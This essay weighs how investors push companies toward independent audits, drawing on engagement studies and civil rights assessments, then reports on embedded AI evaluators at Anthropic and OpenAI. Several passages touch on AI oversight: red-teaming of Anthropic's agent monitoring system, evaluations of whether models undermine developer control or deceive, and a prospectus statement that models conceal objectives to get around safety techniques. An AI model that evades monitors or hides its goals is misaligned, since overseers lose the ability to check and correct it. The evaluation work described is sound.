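*Active Ownership* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2015) examines the records of one large investor with a strong commitment to responsible investment. Between 1999 and 2009, the investor made 2,152 attempts to change something at 613 US companies, and 18% of them succeeded. The success rate was 24% for corporate governance but only 13% for environmental and social matters, which also took more contacts per attempt (3.7, compared with 2.2). Successful attempts took nearly a year and a half on average.

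A request for an AI audit is probably more like the environmental and social requests, because it costs the company money and much of the benefit may go to outsiders. An investor who asked 30 companies and had the same success rate as this one would succeed at about four.

Companies were more likely to agree if they worried about their reputation and had the capacity to make the change. It also helped if the investor had succeeded with the same company before or worked with other investors. Cooperation among investors mattered most on environmental and social issues, where the free-rider problem is likely to be worst. Persistence matters too, since a single letter, call or meeting succeeded only about 1% of the time, according to the fund manager Mirova's summary of another study of private engagement.

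These success rates don't measure how much change the investors caused, because investors choose whom to approach and what to ask for. The investor in Karakaş's study tended to approach companies that were performing poorly. The socially responsible activist fund that Barko, Cremers and Renneboog (2021) studied mostly approached large, visible companies that were performing well. Heeb and Kölbel (2024), in *The Impact of Climate Engagement*, raise the possibility that fund managers ask for things the company already plans to do. Managers meet executives often enough to guess what is coming, and a long list of successes looks good to clients. Anyone comparing the company before and after the request would then credit the manager with a decision the company had already made.

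### An experiment with 300 letters

Heeb and Kölbel avoided this problem by choosing the companies at random. They worked with an index provider, a firm that designs the lists of shares that index funds follow. Its climate indices favoured companies with an emissions target approved by the Science Based Targets initiative, a nonprofit that keeps a public register of such targets. Under the indices' rules, which were already public, companies without an approved target would lose weight every year and drop out by 2030, according to Heeb and Kölbel's 2025 presentation of the study.

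The provider had time to write to only 300 of the 1,227 companies that had no target, so the researchers chose the 300 at random within each country. In February 2022 the provider's chief executive sent the chair of each selected company a letter that explained the rule and asked the company to commit to a target.

A year later, 63 of the 300 companies (21.0%) had set a target or committed to one, compared with 146 of the 927 companies that received no letter (15.7%). If the letters had no effect, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

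Of the 63 companies that made commitments after receiving a letter, about 47 would have done so anyway, judging by the companies that received no letter. The letters produced about 16 commitments, or one for every 19 sent, but without the comparison group the provider could have claimed all 63. If the same proportion held for the investor who asked 30 companies for an AI audit, the investor would have caused only one of the four successes. The proportion could be quite different for AI, but an investor who reports four successes should at least say how many similar companies did the same without being asked.

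Companies seem to have acted on their commitments. Kölbel and Heeb (2024), in *Index Provider Engagement and Climate Action*, a working paper they have since updated, report that the letter raised the share of companies with a target or commitment by 6.4 percentage points within two years and cut companies' reported emissions by about 18% after four years. The emissions cut is surprisingly large. If 18% is the average across all companies that received the letter, the extra commitments can't explain it unless the companies that made them were unusually heavy polluters. The letter may also have prompted cuts at companies that would have set a target anyway, or the estimate may be too high.

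Heeb and Kölbel warn against extrapolating too far. The request was specific and affordable, came from a chief executive, and reminded the company of a credible threat. These features may explain why one letter did so much better here than in the study Mirova describes. The threat did not have to be large. Funds that directly tracked the indices held only about $100 million, but institutions managing far more had licensed them, and companies could not tell how much money would follow the rule.

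An index provider could copy this design for AI by reducing the weight of companies that have had no recent external evaluation. The provider would not need to own shares, so the SEC's limits on what large shareholders may demand would not restrict it. But it would need a public register of evaluations, kept by a body that checks them against a standard, as the Science Based Targets initiative does for companies' climate targets. AI auditing has no established equivalent of that body.

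The result also applies better to banks and retailers than to frontier developers. Heeb and Kölbel left out 63 companies that a large investor coalition was already pressing to set targets, because they expected one more letter to make little difference. The best-known AI developers are in a similar position, since journalists, governments and campaigners already ask them about safety testing.

### Votes that narrowly passed

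Shareholder votes sometimes come close to a natural experiment. *The Vote is Cast* (Cuñat, Gine and Guadalupe, 2010) studied 3,984 governance proposals at large US companies from 1997 to 2007. Comparing all the companies where a proposal passed with all those where one failed would be misleading because, for example, shareholders may vote against management more often at badly run companies, which have more room to improve.

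A company where a proposal got 51% of the vote is probably much like one where it got 49%. Nobody can control or predict a vote that precisely, so luck largely decides which side of 50% a company falls on. Cuñat and colleagues found that, near 50%, winning was unrelated to any company characteristic they could observe. If the companies later differ, the vote is the likely cause.

Close votes also make share prices easier to interpret. When everybody expects a proposal to pass, the price already includes its benefits and hardly moves on the day of the vote. Suppose instead that a proposal would add $100 million to a company's value and has an even chance of passing. The company's market value will include about $50 million of that before the vote. It rises by $50 million if the proposal passes and falls by $50 million if it fails, so the difference between a narrow win and a narrow loss is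 the full $100 million.

In the study, the gap was 1.3% of the company's value, the figure that McRitchie uses to defend Rule 14a-8. Most of the proposals were not binding, but passing narrowly raised the chance that the company made the change by about 31 percentage points. Cuñat and colleagues estimate that each change was worth 2.8%. (Dividing 1.3% by 0.31 would give 4.2%, but a narrow win also makes later proposals more likely to pass, and the lower figure allows for that.)

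The method is sound, but the result doesn't transfer easily to AI. Proposals to weaken takeover defences passed 53% of the time, while those on pay, voting rules and board structure passed less than 10%, so takeover defences account for most of the informative votes. Removing these defences can raise the share price simply because a buyer may then offer a premium, a reason that doesn't apply to AI audits.

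AI proposals have also never been close enough to a majority for this kind of comparison. Cuñat and colleagues cite earlier research that found companies carried out 31.1% of the governance proposals that passed and only 3.2% of those that failed. If AI proposals are similar, a filer who expects to lose can gain more from a settlement before the vote, or from a smaller concession, than from the vote.

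### Civil rights audits

In 2021 investors began asking US companies to hire outsiders to examine how their policies, products and services affected racial minorities. The Conference Board's *Shareholder Voting Trends Brief 2* (2023) reports that shareholders voted on nine of these proposals that year and passed none, then voted on 31 in 2022 and passed eight. Average support was 32% in 2021, according to Minerva's *US racial justice audits on the rise*, and 44.5% in 2022, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *ISS Discusses 2022 Shareholder Resolutions Requesting Civil Rights Audits* (2022). By comparison, AI proposals averaged about 10% support in 2025.

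Investors don't object to independent audits as such, and they distinguished between different kinds. Rival proposals for "non-discrimination" audits received very little support, although they asked for an independent review just as the other proposals did.

Some companies agreed without losing a vote. WilmerHale's *2022 Proxy Season Review* (2022) counts 16 proposals that investors withdrew that year, some after reaching an agreement. Amazon agreed to an audit in April 2022, after a similar request won more than 40% of the vote in 2021. Boards that resisted had reasons that would also apply to AI. The Conference Board notes that these audits can be slow, expensive and complex, and that people may dispute their scope and results.

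The table shows four independent assessments that investors obtained, including two on other subjects.

| Company | Subject | How investors obtained it | Assessor | Time until publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Racial equity among hourly workers | Agreement, April 2022 | Paul, Weiss, a law firm | 28 months |
| McDonald's | Civil rights | Majority vote, 2022 | WilmerHale, a law firm | About two years |
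| Microsoft | Human rights and government customers | Agreement, October 2021 | Foley Hoag, a law firm | 20 months |
| Starbucks | Workers' right to unionise | Majority vote, March 2023 | Thomas Mackall, an individual | 9 months |

PRI's *Advisory Vote on Third-Party Civil Rights Audit at McDonald's Corporation* records that 55.77% of votes supported an audit that would examine harm to civil rights "above and beyond legal and regulatory matters" and recommend improvements. In its audit report, WilmerHale praised the company's "admirable progress" towards its targets for the share of women and minorities in its workforce, according to Insurance Journal (2025). McDonald's dropped the targets in January 2025. ESG Dive reports that the company named the audit as part of the work that led to the decision.

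Amazon's auditors, led by the former US attorney general Loretta Lynch, surveyed thousands of hourly workers and held listening sessions around the country, according to Amazon. Workers told them that the company handled promotions and discipline unfairly, Rosenblatt reports in *Amazon's audit found 'perceptions' of racial inequity in its warehouses*. Amazon published the report on the Friday before a holiday weekend without a press announcement. HR Brew's *As some companies publicly back away from DE&I, Amazon quietly stands firm* (2024) took the publication as a sign that the company was keeping its commitments, but Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Drops DEI From Annual Report as Federal Scrutiny Looms* (2025) reports that Amazon halted some of its diversity programmes the following January.

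The audits probably did not cause these retreats, since many American companies were abandoning diversity programmes under political pressure. But by the time the reports came out, the companies had much less reason to act on them than when investors first asked for the audits. An AI developer could likewise agree to an audit while safety is a popular subject and publish the result after investors have lost interest.

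### Starbucks: an assessment followed by negotiations

By December 2023, workers at about 370 of Starbucks' 9,600 company-owned US stores had voted to join the union Workers United (Newsday, 2023). Starbucks opposed the union, although its human rights policy promised to respect workers' right to organise. New York City's pension funds and three other investors asked the board to commission an independent assessment of whether the company was keeping that promise, including steps to remedy any breaches (New York City Comptroller, 2023). Shareholders passed the proposal in March 2023.

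The board hired Thomas Mackall, who studied documents and interviewed Starbucks staff from July to September. Mackall found no "anti-union playbook", meaning no written plan to break US labour law. But Starbucks had not prepared for the union drive, and apparently none of its staff had understood that the company's human rights policy might require more than obeying US law. Starbucks still had no contract with the union after nearly two years, and Mackall urged it to try much harder to reach one.

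On 8 December, five days before the report came out, Starbucks wrote to the union offering to restart talks. The Republic's *Starbucks labor report — demanded by shareholders — calls for better training* presents the letter as a response to Mackall's advice, and the union said it was willing to return. Starbucks (2023) said it was already working on some of the recommendations. In February 2024 the company and the union agreed to negotiate a framework for contracts.

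The timing suggests that the assessment helped, but Starbucks also faced other pressure. Judges had issued more than 35 decisions in labour disputes with the company since October 2022, and a union coalition had nominated three rival directors that November. The improvement didn't last, as talks broke down in December 2024 and workers went on strike.

The investors who had asked for the assessment criticized how Mackall carried it out in the New York City Comptroller's *Proponents' Review of Starbucks Labor Assessment* (2024). They say they found no evidence that he spoke to any workers who wanted a union. Workers could not have contacted him because Starbucks did not reveal his name until it published the report. The investors also say Mackall relied too heavily on US law, although Starbucks had promised to follow international standards, and did not interview the law firm that ran Starbucks'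 legal fight with the union.

Winning the vote gave the investors no control over the method. They had told Starbucks beforehand that workers' views were essential, but this made no visible difference. An AI auditor could make the same mistake by interviewing the managers who run safety testing but not the engineers who think the tests are inadequate. Investors can ask the company to announce the auditor's name at the start and give staff a confidential way to contact the auditor.

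### Microsoft: an assessment that left out the hardest part

Microsoft's human rights assessment came from a proposal that a religious order, the Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, filed in June 2021. Investors worried that police, immigration agencies and the military might use Microsoft's products to violate people's rights. That October, Microsoft promised to hire an independent assessor and publish the report in 2022, and the investors withdrew the proposal, as Fortune's *Microsoft to commission human rights review in deals with law enforcement, government* (2021) reported. The report appeared in June 2023.

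Foley Hoag's *A Human Rights Impact Assessment of Microsoft's Enterprise Cloud and AI Technologies* (2023) draws on interviews with more than 50 people, including 11 senior Microsoft executives and representatives of 35 outside organisations. Microsoft paid for the work, but Foley Hoag says it remained independent in its research and in deciding the content.

The proposal had explicitly covered the US military. Microsoft argued that including military customers would make the assessment too broad, so Foley Hoag left them out. The firm also did not read individual government contracts, because they were confidential and numerous. Foley Hoag consulted roughly twenty civil society representatives about the military exclusion, and many said they were disappointed.

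Foley Hoag found no case in which Microsoft itself caused harm to human rights. It reasoned that Microsoft mostly sells general-purpose platforms and is less responsible for what customers build on them. Microsoft had more responsibility where its consultants had helped develop the product, as with a surveillance system for New York's police. Foley Hoag recommended that Microsoft be more open, strengthen its internal human rights team and write clearer contract terms.

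Open MIC, a nonprofit that had helped write the proposal, called the results "extremely disappointing". *Microsoft's 2023 HRIA Misses the Mark on Expectations for the Tech Sector*, which Open MIC published, argues that Foley Hoag ignored UN guidance written for technology companies. That guidance says a company can contribute to harm through the way it designs, markets or sells a product, even if somebody else misuses it. Open MIC also objects to Foley Hoag's comparison of cloud and AI services to building materials. But it supported the assessment's recommendations. The main dispute, as at Starbucks, was over the standard used.

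The exclusion of military customers looked worse after The Guardian reported on 6 August 2025 that the Israeli military was using Microsoft's cloud for surveillance. By 25 September another law firm, Covington & Burling, had found evidence for parts of the report, and Microsoft had disabled some of the services involved. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* says the investigators looked only at the company's own business records, not the customer's data. In June 2026 Microsoft announced five sets of changes, including better checks before it signs national security contracts.

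A newspaper therefore achieved more in this area in seven weeks than the independent assessment had in two years, though the comparison is a little unfair because the investors' proposal was about US agencies. Even the assessment they wanted would probably not have examined the Israeli military, but it might have exposed weak checks on military customers in general. Investors behind a later proposal, which Microsoft printed in its voting materials, say that Foley Hoag had recommended an assessment of military contracts and that Microsoft has never publicly confirmed carrying one out.

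The investors withdrew their proposal, their main source of pressure, in October 2021, before Foley Hoag had settled the scope of the assessment. Investors who withdraw a proposal without a written agreement on what the assessor will examine risk losing their influence over the scope.

### Whether investors respond to audits and incidents

Managers would be easier to persuade if accepting independent checks raised their company's share price. Karakaş reports that companies' shares did 7.1% better than expected in the year after a successful engagement began, and no better than expected after an unsuccessful one. The engagement may not have caused the gain, because a company with good prospects may find it easier to grant an investor's request. In the climate experiment, which chose at random which companies received a letter, Kölbel and Heeb detected no effect on companies' value. That is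 mildly reassuring for investors who worry that a request will hurt the shares, but it doesn't support promising the board a higher price.

None of these studies tested an AI audit, and an audit's effect on a large developer's share price would be hard to detect. In the earlier example, the audit's net cost was 0.002% of the company's value, and even the serious incident would cost it only 0.2%. Large technology shares often move by 1% or more in a day for no obvious reason. A flat share price after an audit would therefore not show that investors were indifferent to it.

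Investors sometimes react more strongly to AI failures, but it can be hard to tell what worried them. In February 2023 Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day after an advertisement showed its chatbot, Bard, giving a wrong answer about a space telescope. The mistake was harmless, and investors were probably more worried that Google was falling behind Microsoft, which had presented its own AI search engine the day before. If so, the fall in the share price gave Google a reason to release products faster as well as to test them more carefully.

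There is better experimental evidence on what makes an audit accurate. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues studied pollution audits of 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants normally chose and paid their own auditors. Those auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

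In all four American cases above, the company commissioned its own assessor. Those assessors weren't necessarily dishonest, and the audits at Amazon and Starbucks contained real criticism. But the Gujarat results suggest that investors should care at least as much about who picks and pays an AI auditor as about whether the company has one. The experiment tested several changes together, so we can't tell how much the source of payment mattered by itself.

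### What carries over to AI

AI campaigners can copy much of what worked in other campaigns. Investors have done better when they contacted companies repeatedly rather than sending one letter, worked with allies, and made specific, affordable requests. But the civil rights campaigners of 2022 had much more support from other shareholders than AI campaigners have now.

An AI audit is also harder to specify. Raji and colleagues compared audit systems in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection. Nearly all had specific standards, and all gave auditors some access to confidential information. A pollution auditor can compare a reading with a legal limit, but there may be no agreed limit on how well a model can help with hacking. In this respect AI audits are closer to human rights assessments. Microsoft's critics and its assessor could read the same evidence and disagree about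 what the company was responsible for.

Technical skill alone doesn't solve this problem. Raji and colleagues recount that the US standards agency tested facial recognition software for years without measuring differences between racial groups. After outside researchers published their own audit, the agency found that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. A company can also use a narrow test to deflect wider criticism. Clearview AI advertised perfect accuracy across demographic groups on a test that used a civil liberties organisation's method, while it faced lawsuits over how it had collected people's photographs.

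Law firms carried out three of the four assessments in the table. Their methods, mainly interviews and document reviews, would suit an audit of how a developer decides on releases or handles warnings from its staff, but would not reveal what a model can do. An investor who wants both kinds of information needs to ask for a team that includes technical evaluators with access to the model.

Perhaps the most serious difference is how quickly AI models change. The four assessments took between nine months and more than two years to appear. Starbucks' labour policy stayed much the same over that time, but an AI developer might have replaced the audited model more than once. If investors request a single report, as they did with the civil rights audits, it could accurately describe a model that nobody uses any more. Investors would do better to ask for a new audit of each major release.

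## Case reports: how outside evaluators came into the leading AI companies

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company, with deeper access than the AI shareholder proposals on US ballots have requested. Both companies were privately held at the time, so no shareholder could have used Rule 14a-8 to force a vote. Investors may have asked in private, but Anthropic credits its chief executive's pledge and an agreement with the White House, and OpenAI credits the White House agreement.

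### METR inside Anthropic

METR had been testing Anthropic's models for more than three years before it began working inside the company. METR dates its first evaluation of Claude, and of OpenAI's GPT-4, to March 2023, when no US law required such evaluations. It lists 15 model evaluations. It carried out 12 in partnership with OpenAI, Anthropic or both, and the other three, on Chinese models, without the developers' involvement.

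In October 2025 METR began publishing reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. One review, METR (2026), covered the risks of letting AI automate research. METR issued the review in two versions because it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. Separately, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking parts of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

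METR staff started working at Anthropic on 12 August 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). About a month later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down and to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". He committed Anthropic to giving this access whatever its rivals did. On 29 September Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, cites both Amodei's commitment and the accord.

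The accord can't be why Anthropic first let METR in, since METR had already been there for seven weeks. But Anthropic may have widened METR's access after the accord, and may have known in August that one was coming.

Anthropic has given six METR employees equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) stresses that Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. Its other evaluators include SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Accenture also helps businesses adopt Claude, so an investor could ask how Anthropic applies the rule to it.

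METR published its first findings from inside Anthropic on 5 November, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a multiple of 1.3 or 3, and it guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. This matters to shareholders partly because faster progress makes earlier evaluations go out of date sooner.

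METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and read internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use. But Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and to list the important evidence it could not discuss. Readers therefore know what METR concluded but can't check most of the reasoning.

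Redactions had mattered much less in METR's four-company pilot earlier in the year. METR said then that, apart from a few cases it noted, the redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Deeper access may turn up more evidence that a company won't let outsiders publish.

The access still gave outsiders information they could not have got from Anthropic's public statements. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure was more likely lower than higher, but that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but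 an investor who read only that statement could easily have assumed a much lower number.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few people and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has over it. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

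Gyges's criticism came a month before Anthropic explained its terms, and the lack of a veto addresses part of it. METR also takes no payment, though it gets free use of Anthropic's models. But Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, who have the power of a government behind them, while METR can only publish.

### OpenAI's four agreements

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September to match Anthropic's pledge. Nine weeks later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment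 Pilot with OpenAI* also states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Each evaluator has a different subject. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is about whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them during training, in tests or while staff use them. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will judge whether OpenAI's internal tests catch deception and manipulation. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It will set its own priorities within the agreed access.

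Goodfire studies the inner workings of models. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An investor who counts four independent evaluators at OpenAI should probably count Goodfire separately.

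### What owners will be able to read

The table compares the three arrangements whose publication terms are clearest.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six, with no end date in Amodei's pledge | Six, for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data, records and staff | A handful of models and some internal tests |
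| What the company can remove | Sensitive non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Further limits on publication | No veto | OpenAI must confirm what its staff say, unless Apollo can establish it independently | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What the evaluator can say about the limits | Whether redactions affected its findings | How redactions and refused confirmations affected its conclusions | Which access OpenAI refused, and whether redactions mattered |

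OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication.

These terms are better for investors than the ones OpenAI described a year earlier, when evaluators needed its written approval to publish anything. But Transluce's agreement keeps a version of another rule from those earlier contracts, which treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the evaluator can't publish the results. Investors would particularly want to know about such a model, because a company can run it for months before any customer or outside tester sees it.

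Shareholders get no more from these terms than any other reader does, though a large investor might have negotiated the right to read more. Transluce will send its complete findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, and can take disputes over access or redactions there. That committee can halt a release, but it answers to the foundation rather than to the investors who financed the business.

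The most useful part of each report may be the list of what the company refused. An investor can take that list to a meeting and ask why the company refused, without understanding the technical findings or receiving confidential information. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations may achieve little if they have little influence on actual decisions. An investor could therefore also ask for an example of a training run or release that the company changed because of an evaluator.

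### What Anthropic's prospectus tells buyers

Nolan (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's prospectus describe risks. Anthropic tells buyers that its models do a growing share of its coding and safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work. It also says that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". This is a good argument for giving outside evaluators deep access, although they may find the models' alignment just as hard to measure.

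Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus keeps the promise of embedded evaluators but makes the rest of Amodei's plan for slowing AI development depend on the whole industry. He also thinks Anthropic plays down the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, investors can learn from the prospectus that evaluators will be there, but not how much revenue Anthropic would give up if they found something alarming. A shareholder could ask what the company spends on safety each year and whether it has ever delayed a product because of an outside finding.

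Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic says little about the risks to everyone else and argues for a second prospectus about them. This is the gap between X and the externality in the earlier formula. US securities law requires companies to warn investors about what could hurt the investment, and Anthropic has done so at length.

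A statement in a prospectus is also easier to enforce than one in a blog post. US law lets people who bought shares in an offering sue over a material false statement in the registration documents without proving that the company meant to deceive them. This could cover a false claim about existing evaluators, but probably not a sincere plan that the company later dropped.

### Laws and accords with dates to check

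Governments have given investors several promises to check, most of them with dates.

| Date | Promise or duty | What an owner can check |
|---|---|---|
| Since August 2025 | EU code of practice: companies that sign have outside evaluators test their riskiest general-purpose models, with exceptions | Who tested the latest model, or which exception the company used |
| Since January 2026 | California's SB 53: large developers publish safety frameworks and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing new models | The statement published with each new model |
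| 31 December 2026 | White House accord: six companies hire outside auditors | The auditor's name and what it will audit |
| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act: large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours | Whether the framework gives outsiders a role |
| 31 January 2027 | White House accord: minimum standards for internal controls are due | Whether the standards cover testing by outsiders |
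| 2028 | Illinois law: large frontier developers start annual independent audits | Who the auditor is, what access it had and what the company publishes |

The EU code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is mandatory. A signatory can skip outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if the company searched properly for a qualified evaluator and found none. Meta refused to sign, so its shareholders could ask what it does instead.

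SB 53 requires disclosure rather than an audit, so a developer could comply by stating that it used no outside evaluators. Investors would still learn this without having to meet the company. The RAISE Act also relies on published frameworks and incident reports, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Anthropic had revenue of $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026), or about $1 million every 16 minutes. A company that size would probably worry more about embarrassment than about the fine.

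The accord, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, has the nearest deadline. An investor in any of these companies can write in early January to ask whom it hired. The investor could also ask about the scope of the work, because an auditor who checks internal controls may never test a model. The accord does not cover Microsoft or Amazon, where outside investors hold most of the votes, so their shareholders could ask whether they will follow the same timetable.

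Only the Illinois law makes audits both compulsory and regular. An agreement can lapse when a president loses interest, and a company can let a pilot program end.

### When investors pulled the other way

In the strongest known use of investor power at an AI developer, investors pressed for Altman's return to OpenAI after its board dismissed him on 17 November 2023. Their demand had nothing to do with evaluation. At the time, Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the company, and the venture firm Thrive Capital was preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The dismissal put that sale at risk. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave.

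The board gave in within days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed Altman left. The demands that became public were about Altman's job and the board's membership, not outside testing. The investors may have been right that the company would otherwise collapse, and the dismissal was not over a safety decision. But a director who wanted to delay a profitable release because of an evaluator's report could expect resistance from the same investors and employees.

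Microsoft had earlier played a more direct part in checking OpenAI's models. The two companies ran a joint safety board that was supposed to review major models before deployment. This is the clearest example of an investor helping to assess a developer's work, but the board was hardly independent, since Microsoft wanted the models for its own products. In 2024 Microsoft confirmed that it had tried an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users before the board had reviewed the test.

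Some investors have also opposed laws that would have required audits. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, campaigned against the bill, and the governor vetoed it. The firm objected mainly to the bill's liability rules and its likely effect on start-ups and openly shared models, rather than to audits. The bill would have introduced annual audits two years earlier than the Illinois law will.

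Other investors made different requests or none at all. SoftBank's funding condition concerned OpenAI's corporate structure, and the investor coalition on ethical AI left both developers off its list.

### What brought the evaluators in

The evidence best supports the explanation that Anthropic let outside evaluators in by its own choice. It had worked with METR since 2023, let METR's staff in before the accord, and committed itself without waiting for its rivals. Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it lets evaluators read the evidence and report their conclusions. It may also have had less public-spirited motives, such as shaping future regulation or making its call for an industry slowdown more credible.

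Rivalry and politics explain more at OpenAI. Altman made his promise in response to Anthropic's. According to Mowshowitz, when OpenAI announced its agreements two months later, it presented them as meeting its commitments under the accord and did not mention Altman's promise. Mowshowitz also says that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do any of this. The law didn't require it, but a company that has just signed an agreement with the president has a strong reason to show results. If Nvidia and SpaceX name auditors by 31 December, the accord will be the obvious cause. Its effect on Google and Meta is harder to judge because they had already joined METR's pilot in February.

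Recent accidents probably also helped move the companies from testing finished models to letting evaluators watch the training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught some recent incidents, including one involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo sells evaluation and monitoring, so it has an interest in this argument, but the point about timing is sound.

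Law has had less effect so far than the list of statutes suggests. No US state required an independent audit in 2026, and the EU code calls for outside evaluation without requiring companies to give evaluators the access an employee has. But companies can act before the law requires them to. Illinois passed its law in July 2026, a month before METR's staff arrived at Anthropic, and a developer that expects compulsory audits has good reason to practise with an evaluator it knows. The dates are consistent with Anthropic having admitted METR for this reason, though they don't prove it.

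There is little evidence that customers asked for these evaluators. Business customers often demand security certificates. Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead some customers to delay purchases or ask for more protection in their contracts, but that dispute is about how the government may use Claude, not who tests it.

Insurers have inspected what they cover since the nineteenth century, beginning with steam boilers. They could do the same for AI if they were willing to insure it. Anthropic warns that "no single insurer", and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic incident. Insurers that won't cover such an incident can't require an audit as a condition of that coverage, though they might still require one before covering smaller losses.

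The evidence that investors influenced these decisions is circumstantial. Anthropic announced METR's access 11 days before it published its prospectus, and a company about to sell shares to the public has good reason to look well supervised. Anthropic had probably been preparing the sale for months, so a wish to reassure buyers could also have influenced Amodei's pledge. But METR began reviewing Anthropic's risk reports a year before the prospectus, and OpenAI made a similar promise without listing its shares.

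Investors may have made these arrangements more attractive to Anthropic, but the evidence so far doesn't show that they brought them about. A shareholder's letter, a clause in a funding contract or a former director's account could still show that an investor asked for the evaluators, but such documents seldom become public while a company is private.
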